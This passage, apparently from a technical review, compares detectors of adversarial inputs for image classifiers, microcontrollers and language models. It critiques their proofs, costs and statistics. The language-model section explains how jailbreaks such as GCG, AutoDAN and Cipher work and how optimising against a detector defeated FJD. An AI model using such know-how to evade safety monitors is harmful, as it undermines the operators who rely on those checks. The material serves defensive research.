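KoALA also avoids extra passes. Li and Shoukry replace the classifier's last layer with a step that compares the input's embedding to one prototype per class, usually the average embedding of that class's training images. The detector makes this comparison in two ways and flags the input if the two comparisons give different classes.

One measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prototype c and an embedding p, both scaled so that their numbers are positive and add up to 1, it is:

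KL = Σ cᵢ ln(cᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

The other, which Li and Shoukry call L₀, counts the positions where c and p differ by more than 0.75 times their average difference. KL is meant to respond to small changes spread over many positions, and L₀ to large changes in a few. In this invented example, the embedding of a benign cat is (0.41, 0.29, 0.21, 0.09).

| Prototype | Values | Differences | KL | L₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
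| Cat | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.001 | 4 |
| Dog | 0.11, 0.59, 0.21, 0.09 | 0.30, 0.30, 0, 0 | 0.274 | 2 |

KL gives "cat", which is clearly closer. L₀ gives "dog" because it counts only how many positions stand out, regardless of the overall size of the differences. The two labels differ, so the detector raises a false alarm. This weakness helps to explain why Li and Shoukry have to retrain the protected model on clean images until the two measures agree. Before retraining, a ResNet-18 accepted and correctly labelled only 5.26% of clean images.

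Li and Shoukry prove a theorem under which detection is certain. It has four main conditions:

- The numbers in each embedding and prototype are positive and add up to 1.
- The attack moves the embedding by no more than a fixed distance, and no single number by more than 3/16 of its value.
- Both measures choose the right class for the clean image.
- In at least one position, the prototypes of the true class and the false class differ by more than a certain amount.

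By the theorem, no attack can then make both measures choose the false class. To change the L₀ choice, the attacker must change some positions by a minimum amount, which uses up part of the allowed distance. The remaining distance is too small to change the KL choice.

One step of the proof is wrong. It replaces a logarithm with a simpler, larger expression, then multiplies by the false prototype minus the true one as if that difference were never negative. Each prototype's entries add up to 1, so if the prototypes differ, some entries of the difference must be negative, and the inequality can fail. The error shrinks quickly as the attack gets smaller, so a version with a wider gap between prototypes may still hold.

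Even a corrected theorem would be hard to use. The proof shows that a suitable cutoff for L₀ exists in each case, but the detector uses 0.75 for all inputs. Checking the conditions also requires the clean image's embedding and its true class, which an operator doesn't have during an attack.

In the experiments, 3,345 of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images met the conditions at a budget of 2/255, and KoALA handled every attack on them correctly. It correctly handled only 42% of attacks on the remaining images. With CLIP, a network that places images and text in the same embedding space, 510 of 5,000 images from a smaller version of ImageNet met the conditions. In that test, KoALA flagged or misclassified 44% of all clean images, compared with 5% on CIFAR-10.

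The headline recall of 97% on CIFAR-10 is for KoALA⁺, a version with an extra identifying code for each class and a third measure. This figure is system robust accuracy, because Li and Shoukry count an attacked image as a success if the system still classifies it correctly, but KoALA⁺ flagged 71% of PGD attacks. The basic version adds little computation, raising the time for 128 images from 0.27 to 0.32 seconds on ResNet-18 and from 1.03 to 1.09 seconds on CLIP.

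### A second network for compressed images

*A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas, 2025) pairs the classifier with a copy retrained on compressed images. Compression removes part of an attack, as squeezing does. On CIFAR-10 images attacked with FGSM, the original classifier was 62.72% accurate and the retrained copy was 81.59% accurate.

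The detector makes noisy copies of each input and runs them through both networks. In each network, it compares the copies with samples of every class, which gives a list of distances. If the two lists differ by more than a threshold, it flags the input.

This method uses a second network but still needs a reference set. For each new input, the detector draws stored benign images of every class and, as written, runs them through both networks again. With 10 noisy copies and 10 stored images for each of 10 classes, each network would process 110 images, for a total of 220 passes. An operator could avoid most of these passes by storing embeddings, but DkNN already does that.

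Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas's method detected between 97.8% and 100% of attacks on CIFAR-10, across seven attack types. They set the threshold so that every clean test image passed, which means the absence of false alarms on those images doesn't show how often the method would wrongly flag new ones.

### Comparing an image with fixed text prompts

*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a zero-shot detector that needs only one pass through a second network. The detector measures how close an image's CLIP embedding is to those of ten fixed phrases, such as "An image with corrupted pixels". The operator computes the phrases' embeddings once, in advance.

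Fitting uses 200 clean images to calculate the mean and standard deviation of the similarity to each phrase, and the weights for combining the ten results. Suppose an image's similarity to one phrase is 0.27, and clean images average 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.02. That similarity is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the result for that phrase is +2.5. If another phrase gives +1.0 and both have a weight of 0.7, together they add 2.45 to the score.

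The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of similarities that varies most among clean images. Attacks don't necessarily shift images in the same direction, so only test results support this choice. Averaged over seven attacks, AUC was between 92% and 94% for three classifiers and 85% for a fourth. The detector never uses the protected classifier, so it also works with closed models.

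The CLIP detector mainly detects noise. For the three classifiers with the best averages, its AUC was at least 94% on FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack but between 77% and 87% on CW, whose changes tend to follow the edges of objects. A simple noise estimate that uses no neural network did almost as well on some attacks. With a Wide-ResNet classifier, it matched the CLIP detector's 99.64% on FGSM and reached 97.43% on PGD. The CLIP detector was much better on Square (93.61% against 70.28%) and on CW, where the noise estimate was no better than guessing.

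The term "zero-shot" is also an overstatement. An operator can fit the finished detector on benign images alone, but Krakover and colleagues used attacked images to develop it. They chose the rule for combining similarities on a set that included attacked images, and the results for one of the four classifiers are the figures from that selection test. They also chose the phrases by their performance on validation images, and the similar phrase "A noisy image" failed.

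### One perturbation for every text

UAPAD uses a second pass with text classifiers. It adds the same small change, called the universal perturbation, to every input's word embeddings and flags the input if the predicted class shifts. As in Logit-layer Testing, a small change can often undo the attack, because attackers try to alter a sentence as little as possible.

To find the perturbation, Gao and colleagues start with sentences from an unrelated dataset and adjust their embeddings until the classifier is at least 85% confident about each. They then adjust a random perturbation of fixed size until it pushes most of these inputs into the same class.

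The perturbation is ready before any input arrives, so the second run doesn't have to wait for the first. The operator can put the original and perturbed versions in the same batch, turning 32 inputs into 64. But the perturbation is applied before the first layer, so every layer has to process both versions.

Gao and colleagues' timings show that doing the second run in parallel with the first can add little time if the processor has capacity to spare. UAPAD added 5% to the prediction time for short film-review sentences and 6% for full-length reviews, from 4.33 to 4.61 seconds. Normal prediction took only 27% longer for the full-length reviews than for the sentences, although the reviews are roughly ten times as long. This suggests that the processor had plenty of idle capacity in both tests. UAPAD still has to do the computation for the second run.

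UAPAD's accuracy was between 81% and 96% when the test included only successful attacks, and between 78% and 92% when it also included failed ones. A detector with accuracy in these ranges can still raise many false alarms. In one of the harder tests on short sentences, accuracy was 80.7% and the F1 score was 80.9. If half the inputs were adversarial, this implies a false positive rate of about 20%. UAPAD gives a yes or no instead of a score, so an operator who wants fewer false alarms can only adjust the perturbation's strength. Gao and colleagues tested just one strength.

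### When is the second model free?

| Detector | Extra passes per input | What it adds | Fitted on | Samples stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 1 per type of squeezing | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| BEYOND | 51 | Encoder with 19.7 million parameters | Benign images | No |
| U-CAN with DkNN | None | Small networks | Labelled benign images | Yes |
| KoALA | None | New last layer | Labelled benign images | One prototype per class |
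| Compressive sensing | Many | Copy of the classifier | Benign images | Yes |
| CLIP with text prompts | 1 | CLIP | 200 benign images | No |
| UAPAD | 1 | One perturbation | Unrelated text | No |

A second model adds almost no compute if the service already runs it for another purpose. For example, a photo-sharing site might compute a CLIP embedding of every upload so that users can search by description. Comparing a 512-number embedding with ten phrases takes only about 5,000 multiplications. Without the search feature, the site would have to run CLIP just for the detector. Krakover and colleagues measured 0.0091 seconds per image on one graphics card, so the invented service with 2,000 requests a second would need about 19 such cards at peak.

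The site can reuse the embedding only if it comes from the same image that the classifier receives. If the search feature uses small, compressed thumbnails, resizing and compression may have removed the noise used for detection. The embedding must also be ready before anyone acts on the classifier's answer, but a site may not index photographs for search until hours later. If the site changes encoders, the operator has to refit the detector and possibly choose new phrases.

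The other designs benefit less. An existing embedding would save BEYOND one of its 51 passes. KoALA could use CLIP as its encoder but would have to retrain it, and the new embeddings might no longer match those in the search index. Feature squeezing would need almost no extra compute in a service that already classifies several versions of each image and averages the answers to improve accuracy, provided one of those versions is smoothed or has fewer colours.

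Sharing a public encoder also creates a security risk. Anyone can download CLIP and adjust an image until it both fools the classifier and passes the text-prompt check. Krakover and colleagues attacked only the classifiers, so their results don't show how well the detector would resist such an attack.

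## What works on devices with almost no memory or processing to spare?

A microcontroller is a small, cheap processor used in sensors and household appliances. One common model, the STM32F303RC, runs at up to 72 MHz and has 256 kB of permanent storage and 48 kB of working memory. A classifier that fits on such a chip may leave too little memory for a second network and too little time for a second pass, which would rule out even feature squeezing. Three research groups have tried to detect attacks using only the single pass that the device already runs.

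### Training limits into the network

*The Taboo Trap* (Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues, 2019), first published in 2018, checks for activations (single numbers within an embedding) that are larger than the network normally produces. The method records the largest activation in each layer for every training image, sets each layer's limit at a chosen percentile of these values, and then retrains the network with a penalty for exceeding the limits. If a layer's limit is 6.0, the network learns to keep activations for benign inputs below it, and an input that pushes any activation to 6.3 raises an alarm.

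The penalty as printed counts the activations over the limit. A small change in the weights usually leaves that count unchanged, so the penalty provides no gradient for training. The text instead describes reducing the activations' values, which would work, and the code presumably does that.

Retraining caused little or no loss of accuracy on clean images. A digit classifier stayed at 99%, and a small CIFAR-10 classifier went from 89.48% to 89%. A ResNet-18 rose from 93.83% to 95%, so the training runs probably differed in other ways besides the limits. The reported false positive rate is below 1%, but the results appear to show alarms on 2% of correctly classified clean images.

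The table shows the share of successful attacks that the detector flagged.

| Attack | Digit classifier | Small CIFAR-10 classifier | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget 0.02 | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| FGSM, budget 0.04 | 27% | 6% | 16% |
| FGSM, budget 0.1 | 88% | 64% | 92% |
| PGD, budget 0.07 | 63% | 79% | 94% |
| DeepFool, 5 steps | 14% | 3% | 5% |

The common perturbation budget of 8/255 is about 0.03, which falls between the first two rows, where the detector misses most attacks. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary, so it is unlikely to produce extreme activations. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that iterative attacks can break the detector and say that it is meant for low-compute attacks at scale. It needs very little extra compute for that purpose, because it adds no multiplications or parameters and only compares each activation with a limit.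 On the digit classifier, MagNet added 20% more multiplications, and another detector, SafetyNet, added at least 22 times the classifier's own total.

A manufacturer can also keep the limits secret and vary the layers or ranges between products. Three such choices on the digit classifier caught 94%, 92% and 61% of PGD attacks, but none caught more than 12% of DeepFool attacks. Shumailov and colleagues did not test an attacker who had worked out the limits.

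They followed it with a version that has a guarantee, but two papers describe the guarantee differently. *Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection* (2020) says the scheme is guaranteed to detect attacks of certain sizes, under an assumption. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) says the same scheme guarantees that flagged inputs are adversarial but misses some attacks. An operator who cares mainly about missed attacks needs the first kind of guarantee.

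### Adding up currents in a special-purpose chip

Some experimental chips store each of a network's weights as the conductance of a tiny device and apply each input as a voltage, so the current through the device is the product of the two. The currents from devices in the same column add up by themselves. *DetectX* (Moitra and Panda, 2021) adds the magnitudes of all the column currents in the first layer and uses the total as a detection score.

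Attacked images have slightly higher totals than clean ones, but the difference is too small to use. DetectX therefore trains the first layer to produce low totals for clean images and high totals for images under strong PGD attacks. It then freezes that layer and trains the others on clean and weakly attacked images. Finally, it builds a table that converts each total into the probability that the input is clean. All three steps need adversarial examples, although DetectX stores none of them.

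It also reduces accuracy much more than the Taboo Trap does. On CIFAR-10, the system accepted and correctly classified 80.1% of clean images, compared with 87% for an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 50.1% and 60.2%. For PGD at 8/255, AUC on CIFAR-10 was 89.5% or 99%, depending on the attack's step size, but the AUCs for the same attacks on a smaller version of ImageNet were 65% and 86%.

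The detector used 10 to 25 times less energy than two detectors based on neural networks. However, Moitra and Panda simulated the chip and assumed ideal devices in their main tests. In their preliminary tests, variation between devices lowered AUC.

The DetectX paper also calls its detector immune to attackers who know about it, because the detector is not a neural network. The paper does not test this, and the reason is weak. The detector's total is a simple function of the pixels, and DetectX's own training adjusts it by gradient descent, so an attacker with the weights could use gradients to lower it. The final decision is also partly random. If the table gives an input a 10% chance of being clean, the circuit accepts it 10% of the time, so an attacker who can send the same image 20 times has an 88% chance of getting it through at least once.

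### Reading the power supply

AdvScan runs on ordinary microcontrollers and is meant for closed models, so it uses only the model's answer and the chip's power consumption. The owner puts a 10-ohm resistor in the supply line. The voltage across it follows the current the chip draws, which depends partly on the data being processed. An analogue-to-digital converter records 5,000 voltage readings, which together are called a trace.

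Paul and Zuzak record only the last layer, where a trial attack stood out most. But single traces from a benign and an attacked image still looked almost the same. Averaging 150 traces of each kind revealed a difference, but an attacker may send an image only once. Paul and Zuzak therefore filter each trace, keeping only frequencies within 10 kHz of 26.25 MHz, where every trace had a peak. This removes most of the random noise and makes the difference visible in single traces.

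Before launch, the owner prepares each class in three steps:

1. Record and filter about 100 traces, each from a different benign input that the model puts in that class.
2. Choose one trace at random as the class's template.
3. Calculate the correlation between the template and each of the other traces, and keep the mean and standard deviation of the results.

A correlation of 1 means that two traces rise and fall together, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. For a new input, the detector records one trace, filters it and correlates it with the template of the predicted class. If an attacked "0" has made the model answer "6", the detector compares its trace with the template for "6". A one-sample t-test then measures how unusual the correlation is:

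t = (x̄ − μ₀) ÷ (s ÷ √n)

Here x̄ is the sample mean, μ₀ is the value it is compared with, s is the standard deviation and n is the number of values in the sample. The test converts t into a p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference. AdvScan flags the input if the p-value is below 10⁻⁵.

The formula doesn't specify which n to use, and the choice matters a great deal. Suppose a class has 100 benign correlation values with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.02.

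| New input | Correlation | t with n = 1 | t with n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.89 | −0.5 | −5 |
| Attacked | 0.78 | −6 | −60 |

With 100 benign values, a p-value of 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a t of about ±4.7. Using n = 1 gives the right decision for both inputs. Using n = 100 tests whether the new value equals the benign average. Most benign values differ from that average, so the test would flag about 64% of them. Since Paul and Zuzak report no false alarms, they probably used something close to n = 1, and anyone rebuilding the detector should do the same.

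Even then, the 1 in 100,000 figure depends on the correlations following a normal curve far from the average. The normality check used about 100 values per class, which is too few to show how often such rare values occur.

### What the 40 misses rest on

Paul and Zuzak tested AdvScan on three small benchmark models: a handwritten-digit classifier, a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and a recogniser of spoken commands. They ran each model on two microcontrollers, the STM32F303RC and the STM32L562RE. Across 318,400 inputs, AdvScan missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms.

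The attacks were FGSM and PGD with perturbation budgets from 0.01 to 0.1, and CW with three ways of measuring distance. These cover a reasonable range of strengths but leave out AutoAttack and Square.

The test included far fewer benign inputs than adversarial ones. The researchers don't state how many were benign, but the totals for all three datasets fit a design with 100 benign inputs per class and 100 adversarial inputs for each combination of attack, original class and target class. That would make about 6,400 benign inputs and 312,000 adversarial ones. Zero false alarms in 6,400 benign inputs is compatible with a true FPR of up to about 0.05%, which would mean up to 40 false alarms a day on a device that classifies one input a second.

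The result could also be optimistic if the benign test inputs came from the model's training data, as the templates did. A typical ResNet-20 mislabels roughly 9% of new CIFAR-10 images. If the model labels a benign image of a dog as a cat, the detector compares it with the cat template, so at least some of these mislabelled images should raise alarms. No benign input did, which suggests that the test contained few such mistakes.

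AdvScan's result looks more surprising when compared with that of an earlier detector. *EMShepherd* (Ding, Gongye and colleagues, 2023) used an antenna near a programmable chip and trained only on benign recordings. At a 10% false positive rate, it caught about 94% of attacks on a clothing classifier, but often only 65% to 75% when the false answer was one of three types of clothing that the classifier tended to confuse. CIFAR-10 has similar pairs, such as cats and dogs, yet AdvScan missed only ten of the attacks on it across both boards. A microcontroller does fewer things at once than a programmable chip, so its power supply may reveal more, but an independent replication would be more useful than this explanation.

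Paul and Zuzak tested AdvScan against an attacker who knew the threshold, could see the p-values and kept weakening the attack until it was no longer flagged. In 500 runs per attack, every input that escaped detection had also stopped fooling the model. But this attacker only made the change to the input smaller. A stronger attacker with a copy of the network would try to make the last layer's inputs resemble those of a real member of the false class, so that the power trace would match too. Ding and colleagues call such an attack on their own detector extremely hard, but they did not try one.

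### Heat, age and other devices

The AdvScan tests didn't cover temperature or ageing. Paul and Zuzak expect gradual changes in the hardware to cause false alarms, and recommend repeating the preparation periodically. Repeating it in the field requires trusted benign inputs for every class. They also don't test whether templates from one device work on another of the same model, so a manufacturer might have to prepare each unit separately.

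Heat can distort these experiments. Bouhlal and Brust (2026), in *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin*, found that their readings drifted as the processor warmed up. If they had run all the benign images before the attacked ones, a detector could have scored well just by responding to the chip's higher temperature, so they alternated between the two. Paul and Zuzak don't report the order of their recordings, so drift could have contributed to their result.

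Bouhlal and Brust found that, with the drift spread evenly, the power, temperature and load readings were noisy and largely uninformative. They used the device's built-in monitor, which reports every 10 milliseconds, while an AdvScan trace lasts about 0.05 milliseconds, so their result doesn't contradict AdvScan. It shows that an owner can't replace the resistor and fast converter with the readings a device already provides.

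### What someone has to store and fit

AdvScan stores no adversarial samples, but it does store a small reference set of templates. At 10 kB per trace, templates for ten classes need 100 kB, about 40% of the permanent storage on the STM32F303RC. Checking a new trace takes another 10 kB of working memory. A filtered trace contains little besides one frequency, so an owner could probably compress the templates a great deal.

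The owner can run the detector on the same chip or on a second one. Paul and Zuzak give these times for one input, including 0.96 milliseconds for the model:

| Set-up | Total time |
|---|---|
| Same chip, built-in converter | 2.6 ms |
| Second chip, fast connection (SPI) | 12.6 ms |
| Second chip, slower connection (I²C) | 228 ms |
| Second chip, slowest connection (UART) | 871 ms |

The times for a second chip include transfer times that were calculated, not measured. The device can withhold its answer until the check finishes, or act immediately and receive any alarm afterwards.

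On these figures, AdvScan's own calculations take 1.65 milliseconds, longer than the 0.96 milliseconds needed to run the model again. But 0.96 milliseconds is too short for a standard ResNet-20, which needs about 41 million multiplications. The STM32F303RC completes only about 70,000 clock cycles in that time and would need several hundred milliseconds to run the whole network. Compared with running the model again, AdvScan would save a lot of time with a model of that size and perhaps none with a very small one.

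The same-chip version has a more basic problem, which is that the built-in converters are too slow to capture the signal directly. A converter must take more than two readings per cycle, so a 26.25 MHz signal requires over 52 million readings a second, and the built-in converters manage about 5 million. Ding and colleagues needed far more than the minimum. Their chip ran at 150 MHz, and accuracy in recognising classes from the signal rose from 32% to 65% when they went from 1 to 2 billion readings a second. A slow converter can sometimes pick up a fast signal in distorted form, but the filter described for AdvScan would not work on it unchanged. The built-in converter also takes about 1 millisecond to collect 5,000 readings, so its trace covers a stretch of computation 20 times longer. The converter used for the detection results isn't specified, so the 2.6 milliseconds and the 40 misses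 may belong to different set-ups.

The set-up with a clear technical basis therefore uses another microcontroller and an external converter that takes 105 million readings per second. That is exactly four readings per cycle, which suggests that the converter and the chip shared a clock. If they did, an installer may have to synchronise them too, because the correlation between two nearly pure waves depends mostly on whether their peaks line up. The installer must also find the last layer within the trace. In the tests, trigger signals marked where the layer began and ended, but a closed model may not provide them. Paul and Zuzak suggest locating the layer by its pattern instead, but they did not test this method with AdvScan.

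## Can a language model flag hostile prompts in the pass it already runs?

Before a language model writes anything, it runs the whole prompt through its layers once. This pass produces an embedding for each token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt and a score for each token that could begin the reply. The model computes these numbers anyway to reply, so a detector that only reads them needs almost no extra compute. UAPAD, by comparison, needs a second pass.

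Most of the image detectors above look for a small change with a large effect. A jailbreak has no clean original and no perturbation budget (Section 1), so there is no small change to find. A jailbreak detector has to use other signs, such as improbable wording, an uncertain start to the reply, or embeddings typical of harmful conversations.

### Improbable wording

A perplexity filter flags text that a language model predicts badly. The model gives each token a probability p based on the tokens before it, and the score is:

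perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

If every token in a request has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. An attacker who appends an equally long string of gibberish, with a probability of 0.0001 per token, raises the perplexity to 316.

Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a perplexity filter against two automated attacks in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*. GCG appends an optimised string that usually looks like gibberish, while AutoDAN evolves a readable passage. On the chatbot model Llama 2, the filter caught 98.6% of GCG prompts and no AutoDAN prompts. It wrongly flagged 0.25% of ordinary instructions and 3.55% of items from a question-answering dataset. The threshold was the highest perplexity among plain harmful requests, so setting it required no jailbreak examples.

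Unusually low perplexity can also be a warning sign. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) includes an attack called Cipher, which puts requests in code and follows a fixed format. Flagging high perplexity had an AUC of only 0.7% to 2.7% on these prompts, because nearly all were more predictable than the benign ones. Flagging low perplexity instead would have had an AUC of 97% to 99%, beating the paper's own detector on five of six models. Some of that separation probably comes from the shared format, which an attacker could change.

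Chen and colleagues count one extra pass for the perplexity filter. An operator could avoid that pass by having the protected model score the prompt during its normal pass. Serving software usually computes token probabilities only at the end of the prompt, so it would have to compute them at every position. This extra computation is much smaller than a full pass.

### Confidence in the first token

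Chen and colleagues propose Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD), which detects jailbreaks from the start of the model's reply. They build on a common division of jailbreaks into two types: those that exploit the conflict between the model's training to be helpful and its training to refuse, and those that use a form safety training didn't cover, such as a code or a rare language. They argue that both types should make the model less certain how to start its reply than a benign prompt would.

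FJD takes four steps:

1. Put a short instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant.", before the user's prompt.
2. Run the model as usual and take the logits for the first token of the reply.
3. Divide the logits by a number called the temperature, then convert them to probabilities.
4. Flag the prompt if the highest probability is below a threshold.

A temperature above 1 reduces the model's confidence, and it can also change which of two prompts has the more confident reply. Chen and colleagues give an example with a vocabulary of only three tokens:

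| Prompt | Logits | Confidence at temperature 1 | Confidence at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 9, 1 | 73.1% | 61.8% |
| B | 10, 8, 8 | 78.7% | 57.6% |

At temperature 2, A's logits become 5, 4.5 and 0.5, and its confidence is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.5 + e^−4.5), or 61.8%. A has one token close behind its top token, while B has two that are further behind. Raising the temperature narrows every gap, so the number of competing tokens begins to matter more than how close the nearest one is. Chen and colleagues report that jailbreaks tend to look like B, with the probability outside the top token spread evenly over many others.

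### How well FJD works

The researchers compared FJD with perplexity and two methods that need more computation. SmoothLLM makes ten randomly altered copies of the prompt and combines the replies. GradSafe runs an extra forward and backward pass and examines the resulting gradients. The next table shows AUC on AutoDAN prompts, where "First token" means FJD without the added instruction.

| Model | Perplexity | SmoothLLM | GradSafe | First token | FJD |
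|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 81.7% | 82.0% | 80.3% | 88.7% | 95.8% |
| Llama2-13B | 70.2% | 83.6% | 91.2% | 89.0% | 92.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 74.5% | 78.3% | 78.9% | 17.1% | 79.6% |
| Vicuna-13B | 78.9% | 51.2% | 92.3% | 4.7% | 93.7% |
| Guanaco-7B | 79.6% | 67.0% | 81.9% | 70.8% | 89.5% |
| Guanaco-13B | 77.0% | 55.8% | 74.0% | 77.1% | 74.7% |

FJD performed best on every model except Guanaco-13B, where perplexity did better. It also beat all three baselines on the other kinds of prompt. GradSafe was nearly always the closest to FJD, so the next table compares only those two.

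| Model | Hand-written, conflicting aims: FJD, GradSafe | Cipher: FJD, GradSafe | Hand-written, unfamiliar form: FJD, GradSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 96.4%, 93.9% | 99.0%, 78.6% | 95.5%, 87.8% |
| Llama2-13B | 96.5%, 96.2% | 99.1%, 87.2% | 94.4%, 85.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 80.5%, 78.8% | 86.3%, 70.9% | 79.4%, 78.6% |
| Vicuna-13B | 94.9%, 79.7% | 88.8%, 79.7% | 95.1%, 81.9% |
| Guanaco-7B | 83.1%, 78.0% | 83.0%, 81.1% | 88.8%, 82.7% |
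| Guanaco-13B | 84.4%, 74.0% | 82.2%, 76.9% | 84.0%, 77.1% |

These are small models from 2023, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The newest model in the main tests is Llama3-8B, from 2024. FJD had an AUC of 88% to 94% on attacks transferred to Llama3-8B from older models, and 94% to 96% on attacks transferred to GPT-3.5. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the first token of that reasoning may reveal much less about the prompt.

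The benign prompts came from general chat and question-answering datasets, while the attacks were all built around harmful requests. A detector could therefore also do well on this test by responding to the subject or the style. A harder test would include harmless requests in elaborate role-play and legitimate questions about dangerous subjects.

FJD adds very little compute. On Llama 2, a set of benign prompts took 394 seconds with no detector, 396 with FJD, 405 with GradSafe, 412 with perplexity and 1,568 with SmoothLLM. Even a full extra pass over the prompt adds little here, because generating the reply takes most of the time. However, FJD's added instruction changes the replies benign users receive. Their average similarity to the original replies was 0.74 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, compared with 0.68 for SmoothLLM.

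### When the signal points the wrong way

The "First token" column shows a more serious problem for anyone hoping to do without labelled attacks. First-token confidence had an AUC of 88.7% on Llama2-7B but 17.1% on Vicuna-7B (87.4% and 16.2% without the temperature adjustment). An AUC of 17.1% means that in about 83% of pairs of one jailbreak and one benign prompt, the model was more confident about its reply to the jailbreak.

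The likely reason is that automated attacks often search for wording that maximizes the probability of a chosen opening, such as an agreement to help. When the search succeeds, the model assigns a very high probability to its first token.

An operator who knew this could flag high confidence instead, which would give an AUC of 82.9% on Vicuna-7B and 95.3% on Vicuna-13B, both better than FJD. But neither rule works for both attacks on Vicuna-7B. On Cipher prompts, flagging low confidence gave an AUC of 79.7% on that model, so reversing the rule would reduce it to 20.3%.

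Benign prompts alone can establish the normal range of confidence, but not whether attacks will fall above or below it. A detector could flag both unusually high and unusually low confidence, as Yun and colleagues' detector does with images. But confidence cannot exceed 100%, so if benign prompts already produce values close to that, unusually confident replies won't stand out.

The added instruction corrects the direction in these tests. On Vicuna-7B, it raised the AUC for AutoDAN from 16.2% to 78.6% before any temperature change. Chen and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the model paying more attention to the instruction when the prompt is benign, so that its confidence rises more. The choice of instruction also matters. On Llama2-7B, four alternative instructions all improved the AUC for AutoDAN, from 88.7% to between 91.6% and 96.2%, but three of them slightly reduced the AUC for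 Cipher.

FJD therefore uses labelled attacks in its development, although it appears to need no training. The researchers tried temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one that worked best on training data. A variant called FJD-LI replaces the written instruction with a learned list of numbers, fitted on GCG and AutoDAN prompts. It raised the AUC for AutoDAN on Vicuna-7B from 79.6% to 99.7%. For Cipher, which was not in the training set, the AUC rose from 86.3% to 93.1%.

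An attacker with a copy of the model can also defeat FJD. When Chen and colleagues optimised prompts against both Vicuna-7B and the detector, AUC fell to 47.6%, about the same as guessing. Prompts optimised on a different model were much easier to catch, with AUCs of 89% and 90%.

### The first five tokens

Candogan and colleagues' Single Pass Detection (SPD) handles the problem of direction by learning from labelled prompts. It takes the 50 highest probabilities for each of the first five tokens of the reply and converts them to negative logarithms. A support vector machine (SVM) then classifies the prompt using these 250 numbers.

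SPD's name is slightly misleading, since a model needs another step to write each new token. But it takes those steps anyway, so SPD adds only the SVM's calculation and a short wait before the user sees the reply.

On Llama 2, SPD caught 99.75% of GCG prompts and every AutoDAN prompt, while wrongly flagging 0.25% of benign instructions and none of the question-answering items. On Vicuna-13B, it caught 95.75% of AutoDAN prompts, even though first-token confidence alone ranks AutoDAN and benign prompts in almost completely the wrong order on that model. It also wrongly flagged about 12% of benign prompts there.

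SPD also works with some closed models, because their providers reveal the five most likely tokens at each position. Candogan and colleagues used these for the first 25 tokens and caught 87% of attacks on GPT-3.5, 85% on GPT-4 and 91% on GPT-4o-mini, with false positive rates between 9% and 14%. The GPT-4 result comes from only 40 attack prompts, and the SVM was trained on only 15 others.

SPD needs few examples, but its SVM may keep some of them as support vectors, as the detectors that FADER shrinks do. For Llama 2, SPD trained on 200 attacks and 400 benign prompts. If the SVM kept all 600, storing a 250-number summary of each would take 0.6 MB at four bytes per number. The summaries don't contain the prompts' text, so they pose less of a privacy risk than stored messages.

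### Reading an embedding directly

A detector can use the token probabilities that the pass outputs and also the embeddings the model computes them from, which papers on language models usually call hidden states. The simplest detector that uses embeddings is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding.

Yu, Wang and colleagues argue in *Test-Time Immunization* (2025) that the last token's embedding is poorly suited to detecting hostile prompts, because the model uses it to predict the next word. They add a trained "gist token" after the reply and classify its embedding from a middle layer. The model keeps its intermediate results for earlier tokens, so it only has to process the gist token. This check raised the average time per request from 7.18 to 7.21 seconds, whereas asking the model to judge its own reply raised it to 36.13 seconds.

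The detector's training data paired plain harmful questions with harmful answers or refusals, and ordinary questions with ordinary or harmful answers. It contained no jailbreaks. The detector therefore learns to recognise a harmful reply, however the attacker obtained it. On Llama2-7B, it caught 98.9% of attacks that fill the prompt with examples of harmful answers, with a 0.6% false positive rate. A linear probe on the last token caught 77.4%, with a 0.7% false positive rate.

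On Llama3-8B, however, the gist token detected only 18.2% of attacks. Yu and colleagues suspect length was the problem, since the training questions averaged 13 tokens and the attacks on this model averaged 3,061. Continuing to train the detector on prompts it had flagged raised the rate to 40%.

### Why long prompts defeat a simple probe

Kramár and colleagues at Google ran into the same problem when building probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A basic probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose ten hostile tokens score +8 each and all others score −1. The average is +3.5 in a 20-token prompt but almost exactly −1 in a 900,000-token prompt, so the probe misses the attack in the longer one.

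Using the highest score instead of the average fixes this, but a long benign prompt then has hundreds of thousands of chances to produce one stray high score. One probe of this kind wrongly flagged 82% of very long benign prompts. The researchers chose a design that calculates a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and takes the highest of those averages.

The table compares error rates for the basic probe, the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to classify the prompt.

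| Test | Basic probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| False alarms, very long ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Missed, short attacks | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
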